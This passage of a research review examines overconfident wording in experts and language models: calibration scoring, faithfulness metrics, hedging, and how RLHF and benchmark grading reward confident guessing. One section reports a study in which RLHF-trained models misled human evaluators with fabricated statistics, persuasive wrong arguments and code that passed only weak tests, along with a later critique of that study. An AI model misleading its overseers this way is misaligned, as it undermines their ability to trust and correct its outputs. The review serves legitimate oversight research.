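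Now suppose that one expert guesses instead, and that the client later learns only the right answer. If the guess is right, he looks like someone who knew, and the client's belief rises to 1. If it is wrong, the client learns that he was guessing, but competent and incompetent experts without an answer had the same reason to guess, so her belief stays at 0.375 or higher. On average, guessing earns him at least

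$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.75,$$

twice as much as admitting ignorance. Every expert without an answer therefore prefers to guess, and honesty collapses. The client can check every prediction and still never hear "I don't know."

This conclusion depends on the assumption that experts with the same incentives act alike, and that clients expect them to. If clients could treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, experts would sometimes stay honest. Backus and Little consider that threat unconvincing, because a competent expert facing an unanswerable question has just as much reason to guess as an incompetent one.

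Experts can become honest again if the client also learns whether the question was answerable, for instance by asking other experts to review it. A competent expert facing an unanswerable question now has a good reason to say so, because the review will confirm it and the client will still give him a 0.5 chance of being competent. If he guesses, the review will show that he guessed. An incompetent expert also does better to say "I don't know," though he can't be sure what the review will find. By admitting ignorance, he keeps a reputation of 0.5 if the question was unanswerable and loses it otherwise, for an average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. By guessing, he succeeds only if the question was answerable and he picked the right answer, for an average of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

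In general, if $a$ is the share of questions that are answerable, $c$ the share of experts who are competent and $g$ the chance that the best guess is right, every expert can be honest when

$$a \le \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

In the example, this limit is about 45%. If a larger share of questions is answerable, incompetent experts sometimes guess, but competent ones can still admit ignorance. If the client learns whether the question was answerable but not the right answer, the limit falls to $c/(1+c)$, or one third in the example. In that case, the experts must also care at least a little about the quality of the client's decision. Backus and Little conclude that organizations that face many hard questions should have experts managed by other experts, who can recognize when a question has no answer.

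### Stated and private confidence

*Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) tested whether advisers express more confidence than they privately hold. In the first study, 216 online workers made ten predictions about stock prices. They were right 53% of the time but reported an average confidence of 81%. Some made their predictions privately, and others sent their confidence ratings to a supposed client who could choose to pay for their advice. After the first round, the client became less likely to hire advisers who had been confident and wrong. Advisers were still more overconfident than people who answered privately, and they were no less so in the final round.

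In a second study, 362 workers rated the same stocks twice, first publicly as advice to a client, then privately for a reward that favored honest probabilities. Half gave the chance that "I can accurately tell you" whether a stock would be above a certain price, wording that drew attention to their own competence. These people reported more confidence in public than in private. The other half gave the chance that the stock would be above or below that price, and their public and private ratings did not differ significantly.

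Participants were also overconfident in private, so their public overconfidence was part misjudgment and part exaggeration for an audience. The size of the difference between public and private ratings is uncertain because the private ratings always came second and carried a different reward. Online workers predicting unnamed stocks also have less at stake than professional advisers. But if the pattern holds for experts, asking for the probability of an event rather than for confidence in one's own judgment could remove some of the exaggeration with little extra effort.

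### Testing assessors with known answers

An overseer can measure an assessor's calibration by including questions to which only the overseer knows the answers. Roger Cooke's classical model, used in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, does this with "seed questions". For each question, the expert usually gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

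If $p_i$ are these expected shares and $s_i$ the shares observed over $N$ questions, the mismatch is

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the assessed expert by chance. Statisticians approximate it by comparing $2N \cdot I(s,p)$ with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means chance is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch.

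An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrow compared with the full span of plausible values. Suppose two engineers each answer ten seed questions about quantities that could lie between 0 and 100. The cautious engineer's low, middle and high figures are typically spaced like 20, 50 and 80, and the bold engineer's like 40, 50 and 60.

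| | True values below the low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high figure | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Cautious engineer | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Bold engineer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 |

The bold engineer's answers look much more useful, but only four of the ten true values fall between his low and high figures, when nine should. When the overseer combines their estimates for a question whose answer nobody knows, the model weights each engineer by the product of the two scores, so the cautious one counts about 75 times as much. The overseer can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it. With a suitable minimum, an expert can get the highest long-run score only by stating her true beliefs, so she has no incentive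 to sound surer than she is.

Professional studies using this method suggest that poor calibration is common. In 33 studies carried out after 2006, 227 of 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. In 26 of the 33 studies, weighting experts by their scores gave better results than weighting them equally or averaging their stated figures. That comparison favors the method because it used the same questions to set the weights and to grade the results, but the score-based weights also did better than equal weights on questions held back for testing. Most of the evidence comes from people who practice the method.

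The seed questions have to come from the expert's own field. In one early study, experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance on questions about their work. Peer opinion may be a poor substitute too. In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, those with higher ratings tended to perform worse. Good seed questions are hard to find in fields where outcomes take years to appear, but an organization that commissions AI evaluations could ask evaluators to predict the results of tests it has already run.

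## How can overconfident wording be detected in model outputs?

Researchers detect overconfident wording by scoring how certain a text sounds and comparing that score with either the model's own confidence or the share of its claims that prove correct. They can estimate the model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. Comparing wording with the model's confidence works even on questions whose answers nobody has checked, but it cannot reveal when a model is confident and wrong.

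### Scoring a single response

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) sets out the procedure that most later studies adapt. A response can make several claims with different degrees of certainty, so a second language model, acting as a judge, first splits it into separate assertions. The judge then scores each assertion's decisiveness from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion from its wording alone.

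The researchers estimate the model's intrinsic confidence by asking it the same question 20 more times, with random sampling so that its answers can vary. The judge counts how many of the new answers contradict the original assertion. If five of the 20 do, the model's confidence in the assertion is 0.75.

The faithfulness of a response with $N$ assertions is one minus the average gap between the two scores:

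$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model writes, "The Øresund Bridge connects Denmark and Sweden. It opened in 1999. I'm fairly sure it is 8 kilometers long." The scores might be as follows.

| Assertion | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It connects Denmark and Sweden | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| It opened in 1999 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
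| It is 8 kilometers long | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the response scores 0.8. An overseer would learn more from the individual gaps, since they would lead her to check the opening year first (the bridge opened in 2000). The formula also uses only the size of each gap, not its direction, so a response that hedged too much could get the same 0.8. And a long response can score well despite a serious mismatch. If the model had added seven more assertions with no gap, the score would rise to 0.94, although the wording about the year would be just as overconfident.

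### Averaging over many responses

A plain average of faithfulness scores depends heavily on how confident the model happens to be. A model that always sounds completely certain would score 0.95 on an easy quiz where its average confidence is 0.95, even though it never adapts its wording. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues use a measure called cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. They sort responses into ten equal ranges of confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), find the average faithfulness $\bar{F}_j$ in each range, and give all ten the same weight:

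$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\bar{F}_j.$$

If a model always sounds certain, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness equals its confidence. Its average faithfulness in the ten confidence ranges is therefore about 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The mean of these ten values is 0.5, so researchers treat that as the baseline.

However, a model can score above 0.5 without matching its wording to its confidence. If it worded every claim as equally likely to be true or false, with a decisiveness of 0.5, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence would be 0.25 and its cMFG would be 0.75. Yona and colleagues state that a random level of decisiveness also gives 0.5. That holds if the level is always either 0 or 1, but if it is spread evenly over the scale, the score is about 0.67. A moderately good cMFG is therefore convincing only if decisiveness also rises and falls with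 confidence.

In the models tested so far, how certain the wording sounds mostly doesn't match how confident the model is. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, using a score called cMFG to measure this match. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four simple prompts for each set, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Models also didn't reliably sound less certain on the question sets where they were less confident. For 14 of the 16, the rank correlation between confidence and expressed certainty across the sets was between −0.22 and 0.23.

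The equal weighting causes trouble with reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. Their average confidence over a trace often stays within a narrow range. Suppose it always lies between 0.6 and 1 and the wording matches it perfectly. Six of the ten ranges are then empty, and if a researcher counts them as zeros, the model scores 0.4. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore use a modified version, cMFG*. They divide the traces into groups of equal size, ordered by confidence, and weight each group by the width $w_j$ of the confidence range it covers:

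$$\text{cMFG*} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \bar{F}_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The change correctly gives the perfectly faithful model a score of 1, but it also removes the 0.5 baseline. A model that always sounded certain, with confidence spread between 0.6 and 1, would score 0.8. So a reasoning model's cMFG* of 0.78 is not evidence that it expresses uncertainty better than an ordinary model with a cMFG of 0.60.

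### Faithful wording can still be wrong

Suppose the model had given 1999 as the bridge's opening year in all 20 extra answers. Its confidence would be 1, so stating the year flatly would be perfectly faithful, even though the year is wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes." They argue that faithful wording is still a realistic goal because a model needs only to report its own state, not to know whether that state matches the world. An overseer would learn from such wording only whether the model would probably repeat its answer.

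A reasoning model can get almost the same faithfulness score on two sets of problems even when its accuracy on them differs greatly. Gani and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the traces of a larger one. It solved 63% of a set of competition mathematics problems but only 6% of HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions. Its faithfulness score, cMFG*, was 0.788 on the first and 0.785 on the second when confidence was estimated from the probabilities of its words. The average decisiveness of its steps fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. The lower figure describes individual steps and doesn't mean the model claimed a 68% chance of being right on HLE, since a trace can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer.

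To find errors of this kind, researchers have to compare confidence with accuracy, usually with the expected calibration error (ECE). Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured it for three models from 2024 in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. When GPT-4o answered expert-level physics questions and stated its confidence in each answer, it was right 43% of the time and its ECE was 43 points. On high-school biology, it was right 95% of the time and its ECE was 3 points. The researchers then showed it ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. The error on expert physics fell to 21 points. However, an estimate for ten questions together is of limited use to an overseer, because she can't use it to decide which of the ten to check.

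Improving calibration against accuracy may not make wording more faithful. Other researchers had developed a prompting method to improve factual calibration, in which models recall facts and reflect on them before giving their confidence. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a set of questions about little-known people and things, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score (cMFG) fell from 0.57 to 0.21.

### What each measurement needs and how it can fail

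The choice of method depends partly on how much access an evaluator has to the model.

| Comparison | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wording with the consistency of repeated answers | Ten to 20 extra answers per question | Repeated errors count as confidence |
| Wording with word probabilities | The model's probabilities, which not every developer provides | Probabilities partly reflect the phrasing rather than the claim |
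| Wording with a score from the model's internal activations | Full access to the model | Evaluators cannot use it on closed models |
| Confidence with accuracy | Correct answers and many graded responses | It is unavailable when nobody knows the answers |

Repeated answers give only a rough estimate of a model's confidence in any one claim. If a model would contradict a claim half the time, the estimate has a typical error of 0.11 with 20 answers and 0.16 with ten. When responses are long, a new answer may not mention the claim at all, and Liu and colleagues count each such case as half an agreement. If a model mentions a person's birth year once and leaves it out of all 20 new answers, its estimated confidence in the year is 0.5, whatever it would have answered if asked directly.

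Decisiveness scores depend on the LLM judge, and small changes to the judge's instructions can change the scores a lot. Liu and colleagues compared judges' scores for short hedged answers with people's ratings of the same hedges. Scores from the original 2024 method's setup correlated with the human ratings at 0.21, while scores from their own setup correlated at 0.67. Gani and colleagues later reached 0.88 with a newer judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.63 on longer texts, where certainty depends on much more than one hedge.

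Even the better judge makes errors large enough to affect the results. Its mean squared error was 0.019 on short answers and 0.038 on long texts, so its scores were typically off by about 0.14 and 0.19. Because faithfulness counts gaps in both directions, these errors can make a perfectly faithful model look unfaithful. The example ratings in the judge's instructions are also hard to reconcile. A sentence saying a man was "probably" born in a certain French town is rated 0.689, while one saying something is "likely" to affect evolution is rated 0.267. This may be because some human ratings measured how probable a phrase makes a claim sound and others measured how forceful a whole text is.

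Evaluators need to treat refusals separately. The instructions give "not enough information" the maximum decisiveness of 1, presumably because it is a firm statement that there is no answer. An evaluator who includes these replies in the average could mistake a model that often declines to answer for one that overstates its claims.

### Hedging words and intrinsic confidence

A model might use "perhaps" when it is more confident than a person using the word would be, but the word would still be informative if the model used it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests for this consistency in 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. The researchers told the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedge that a model used at least ten times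 on a set, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence across the sentences containing that hedge.

They then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. The average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, on new questions from the same set, and from 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from other sets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who had worked out what "probably" meant in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question could therefore badly misjudge what it meant in answers to another kind.

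Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, partly because its confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used. Within a set, the average confidence behind each hedge had a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean across hedges. Such uniform confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn very little from which hedge the model chose.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to another, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rank correlation between sets was 0.86 with unhedged sentences counted as their own category and 0.39 without them. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27, although for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B it did not fall. An overseer can reasonably take a hedge from most of these models as a sign of lower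 confidence, but she should not infer much from the difference between "probably" and "possibly."

### Reasoning traces

A long trace gives an overseer more wording to misread. Gani and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics, science, law, multi-step puzzles and the expert-level questions in HLE. A judge scored how decisive each step in a trace was. The final answers were multiple-choice options or exact values, so they contained little wording to score.

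The researchers estimated confidence in three ways. The first used the model's internal activations and carried part of each step's confidence over to the next. The second used the probabilities of the most likely next words. For the third, they gave the model its own trace up to a certain step, had it continue ten times, and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step. This third method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it to at most 20 steps per trace. The table gives averages over the five subjects for two of the models.

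| | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Decisiveness of steps | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Confidence from activations (cMFG*) | 0.73 (0.77) | 0.81 (0.73) |
| Confidence from word probabilities (cMFG*) | 0.77 (0.78) | 0.69 (0.76) |
| Confidence from repeated continuations (cMFG*) | 0.68 (0.66) | 0.76 (0.67) |

The three methods of estimating confidence give different results for DeepSeek-R1-8B. Its average decisiveness is slightly below its confidence on two methods and slightly above it on the third. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence across traces averaged 0.63 with word probabilities but only 0.10 with repeated continuations. An evaluator could therefore report that wording tracks confidence fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the method they chose.

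The traces did not usually sound more confident than the models were. Confidence estimated from activations exceeded the decisiveness of the wording in 65% of cases and fell below it in 27%. Confidence estimated from word probabilities was also more often above decisiveness than below it, while estimates from repeated continuations were above and below nearly equally often. A model can therefore sound less confident than it is and still sound much too confident for its accuracy.

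Training a model to reason can widen the gap between its wording and its internal confidence by adding hesitant language. Gani and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, average decisiveness was 0.80 for the original and 0.46 for the trained version, but confidence estimated from activations was slightly higher in the trained version (0.89, against 0.84). The cMFG* was 0.82 for the original and 0.53 for the trained version. The trained version's traces contained more self-questioning and correction, which an overseer could easily mistake for real doubt.

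This result covers only two small models and their retrained versions, and other studies have been more favorable. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite research in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models did.

### Putting known probabilities into words

A poor faithfulness score may reflect a poor estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence, which is difficult to estimate. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) avoided this problem in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* by giving models the numbers to describe. They simulated 100 forecasts with different levels of likelihood and uncertainty, and gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, a sample of 100 probabilities from each forecast. The models chose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain," and one of seven for uncertainty. The researchers set the forecasts in six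 contexts, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations, and repeated each test ten times.

The models usually chose the same phrase when shown the same forecast again, but their phrases did not reliably match the numbers. They did considerably worse on uncertainty than on likelihood, and changing the context alone could change their choices. The researchers then gave the models the likelihood and a measure of certainty directly, instead of having them work these out from the samples. This made the models less sensitive to context but did not fix the mismatch, so at least part of the difficulty seems to be in turning numbers into words.

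The scoring mainly checked whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, so a model that described every risk as one step likelier than it was could still do well. However, the scoring may have been too strict in penalizing models for leaving phrases unused. Even the most uncertain forecasts had a standard deviation of no more than about 0.07, so a model that sensibly described nearly all of them as fairly certain would have lost points. This might explain some of the poor results on uncertainty.

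### Rewriting text to match confidence

When a model's confidence is low, a developer can withhold the answer or hedge its wording. Confidence does not cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones, so withholding low-confidence answers also removes correct ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues (2026), a model was wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% required withholding 52% of the model's correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers available while warning the reader that they may be wrong.

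The simplest way to change a model's wording is to ask it to. Liu and colleagues wrote prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer. The prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the results to the original answers 83% of the time. When Gani and colleagues tried similar prompts on reasoning models, average faithfulness hardly changed.

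Developers can instead edit the text after the model has written it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up a suitable hedge and rewrites the answer around it. Because readers interpret the same words differently, the system represents each hedge as a spread of perceived probabilities rather than a single number.

The researchers built the list of hedges by collecting phrases from three recent language models, and had another model insert each phrase into a range of statements. Several LLM judges rated how confident each statement sounded. For each hedge, the researchers fitted a Beta distribution to the ratings, which is a curve over the range 0 to 1 defined by two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and $\alpha+\beta$ is larger when the ratings agree more closely.

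The system estimates the same kind of curve for the model's original answer and corrects its mean with a formula fitted to answers that the researchers had already graded:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr).$$

Here $\text{logit}(\mu) = \ln(\mu/(1-\mu))$, the function $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers. If $w$ is 0.5 and $b$ is −0.625, an answer that sounds 95% certain gets a corrected mean of 0.70, and one that sounds 60% certain gets 0.40. The system keeps the original level of agreement, finds the hedges whose curves are closest to the corrected curve, and passes them to a language model that rewrites the answer. "It's certainly Dodoma" might become "It's probably Dodoma."

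Yeh and colleagues also report a measure they call faithfulness, but it compares the wording with the truth, whereas the studies above compare it with the model's own confidence. For each claim, they calculate how far a reader's belief would have to move once she learned whether the claim was correct:

$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot\text{KL}\bigl(\text{Beta}(\alpha+y,\ \beta+1-y)\ \|\ \text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\bigr),$$

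where $y$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Lower values are better. Incorrect claims that judges agreed sounded confident averaged 2.93. Incorrect claims that sounded somewhat less confident, and on which the judges disagreed, averaged 0.49.

Across five open models and three sets of questions, the system improved this measure by up to 66% and calibration by up to 58%. These best results came from questions of the same kind as those used to fit the correction. The confidence behind a hedge can vary considerably between kinds of question, so developers would need graded answers from the field where they plan to use the system. The system's list of hedges also comes from ratings by language models, and people may interpret the rewritten answers differently.

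As long as $w$ is positive, the correction also keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. The system can instead take its estimate from word probabilities or repeated answers, which may separate right from wrong answers better than the original wording does. If they do, the rewritten text can give an overseer information that the original lacked.

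## Does training make models sound surer than they should?

Training on human ratings probably makes language models sound surer, mainly by discouraging hedges rather than by encouraging words that express certainty, such as "clearly". There is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size, and most of the evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Most tests of language models also reward guessing, which is another likely cause of confident errors.

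Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. This tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because the model scores best on average when the probability it gives each possible next word matches that word's true frequency. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model were too sure of its more likely outputs, rescaling its probabilities would improve its score, so training should remove the error. They reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after later training.

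That later training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If people tend to reject hedged answers, the reward model can learn to score them lower, and adjusting the language model can amplify the effect.

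### From raters to reward models

Zhou and colleagues looked for rater bias in four sets of paired answers used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Since each pair has one rejected and one chosen answer, about 53% of the answers with hedges were rejected, compared with 52% of those with boosters. In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain answers to both, and they preferred hedged answers 8% less often than boosted ones.

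So raters slightly disliked hedges and didn't favor boosters. Their dislike of hedges may partly reflect a preference for correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with boosters 53% of the time. A rater who cared only about accuracy would have rejected more of the hedged answers.

The reward model had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals, with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's." Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The quality of the answers cannot explain the gap, because there were no answers. Reward models usually convert a difference in scores, $d$, into a predicted chance that raters will prefer the higher-scoring reply:

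$$P(\text{preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

On that reading, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, far above the slight preference in the data. The gap might be smaller for complete answers, and Zhou and colleagues tested only one reward model.

A language model trained to maximize these scores would score higher by dropping its hedges but lower by adding boosters to plain statements. It should therefore learn to make plain statements. Consistent with this, only about 5% of the nine models' answers contained a hedge or booster when the prompt did not ask for one. Readers rely on plain statements nearly as much as on boosted ones, so removing hedges is enough to make a model sound overconfident. An evaluator who counted only boosters would miss most of this effect.

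Zhou and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. When prompted to express certainty, the pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers used more hedges than boosters, while the version with RLHF used more boosters. This fits the reward scores, which are higher for boosters than for hedges among answers that express a level of certainty. But the three versions may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that RLHF caused the reversal.

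### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to confidence expressed as a number instead of in words. They took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test set and added a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a high rating than with a low one, even if it was the worse answer of the pair. When the worse answer had the high rating and the better answer had the low one, reward models chose the worse answer much more often than without ratings.

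Leng and colleagues used RLHF to train two versions of Meta's Llama3-8B to see whether this bias affects the finished model. The first version's training prompts never asked for a confidence rating. For the second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model's bias could affect the ratings directly. They tested both versions on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the model before RLHF, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the 12 tests for the first version and rose in nine of the 12 for the second. When the second version answered without step-by-step reasoning, its ratings separated right from wrong answers hardly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52.

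This is fairly direct evidence that a biased reward model can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. The results for Mistral-7B, the study's other model, were less consistent.

The improvement in the first version is also less encouraging than it looks, because the model became more accurate without becoming less confident. On school mathematics problems with reasoning, its ECE fell from 0.44 before RLHF to 0.26 after, while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so this model's average confidence was about 98% before RLHF and nearly 100% after.

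### Persuading evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the whole process from training to human judgment of the results. They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, in this case correctness. The human reward is the verdict of an evaluator with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict. RLHF raises the training reward, and the danger is that it raises the human reward without raising the oracle reward.

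In one task, based on the QuALITY dataset, Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a task-specific reward model, based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model, based on users' preferences between chatbots.

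In the other task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs for problems from the APPS dataset. A program was correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average, but the training reward required it to pass only the two simplest. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could consult the passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which version had produced them.

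| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. False acceptance rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds, against 540), so they had not become careless.

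Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. The problem seems to be what the training rewarded rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study does not separate the effect of tone from that of other changes after RLHF. The QuALITY model's fabricated statistics and quotations became more convincing, and its arguments consistently supported its answer, whereas the earlier version's sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. As a result, evaluators accepted incorrect programs substantially more often, and confident wording can hardly have been the cause. Both models were small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

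In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and found a more serious problem. The QuALITY reward models were never given the passages. The language model received only about the first 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of these shortened passages insufficient to answer the question. The language model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have determined whether its answers were correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

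They then reran the general-reward version with full passages, step-by-step reasoning and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not improve, but the choice of model or the lack of reasoning may also have contributed to the original result.

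Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut off during training. They report that Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic because human evaluators often cannot read everything either.

The human results still show that people accept persuasive wrong answers, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers. They are more relevant to oversight where neither the model nor the grader can consult the evidence, because the grader then has little to judge by except how convincing an answer sounds.

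In the rerun, a reward model trained on general preferences raised accuracy by 23 points once it could see the passage. This result also counts against a stronger claim in a philosophical paper without experiments. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient," meaning that a model gains nothing by becoming more accurate.

### Tests that reward guessing

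Kalai and colleagues offer a rival explanation for confident errors that doesn't depend on biased raters. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know." Of the ten well-known tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know," and one gave partial credit. Developers compete on these scores, so they have reason to prefer models that guess.

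Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The incentive to guess resembles that of the consultants in Backus and Little's model, who lose more by admitting ignorance than by answering wrongly.

This account better explains why a model answers at all than how it words the answer. "I think it's July 3" would usually earn the same mark as "It's July 3," so right-or-wrong grading gives the model no reason to drop the hedge, but raters who dislike hedges do. The two explanations are therefore compatible. A developer may need both new tests to discourage guessing and new instructions for raters to keep the reward model from favoring flat statements, since neither change would solve the other problem.

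Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, $t$, to the instructions of existing tests and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure would expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, and one that is 80% sure would expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so only the second should answer. This would discourage wild guesses, but a model could still word its 76% answers exactly like its 99% answers.

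### Rewarding accurate confidence

To encourage finer distinctions, a developer can reward the stated probability itself. The reward should be a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best average score by stating the probability it actually has. The Brier score is one. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $q$, its average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

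which is smallest when $q = p$.

A simpler rule might add $q - 0.5$ points for a right answer and subtract the same amount for a wrong one. This rule is not proper, even though it rewards confidence in right answers and punishes it in wrong ones. The table compares the two rules for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty (lower is better) | Average points under the simpler rule (higher is better) |
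|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

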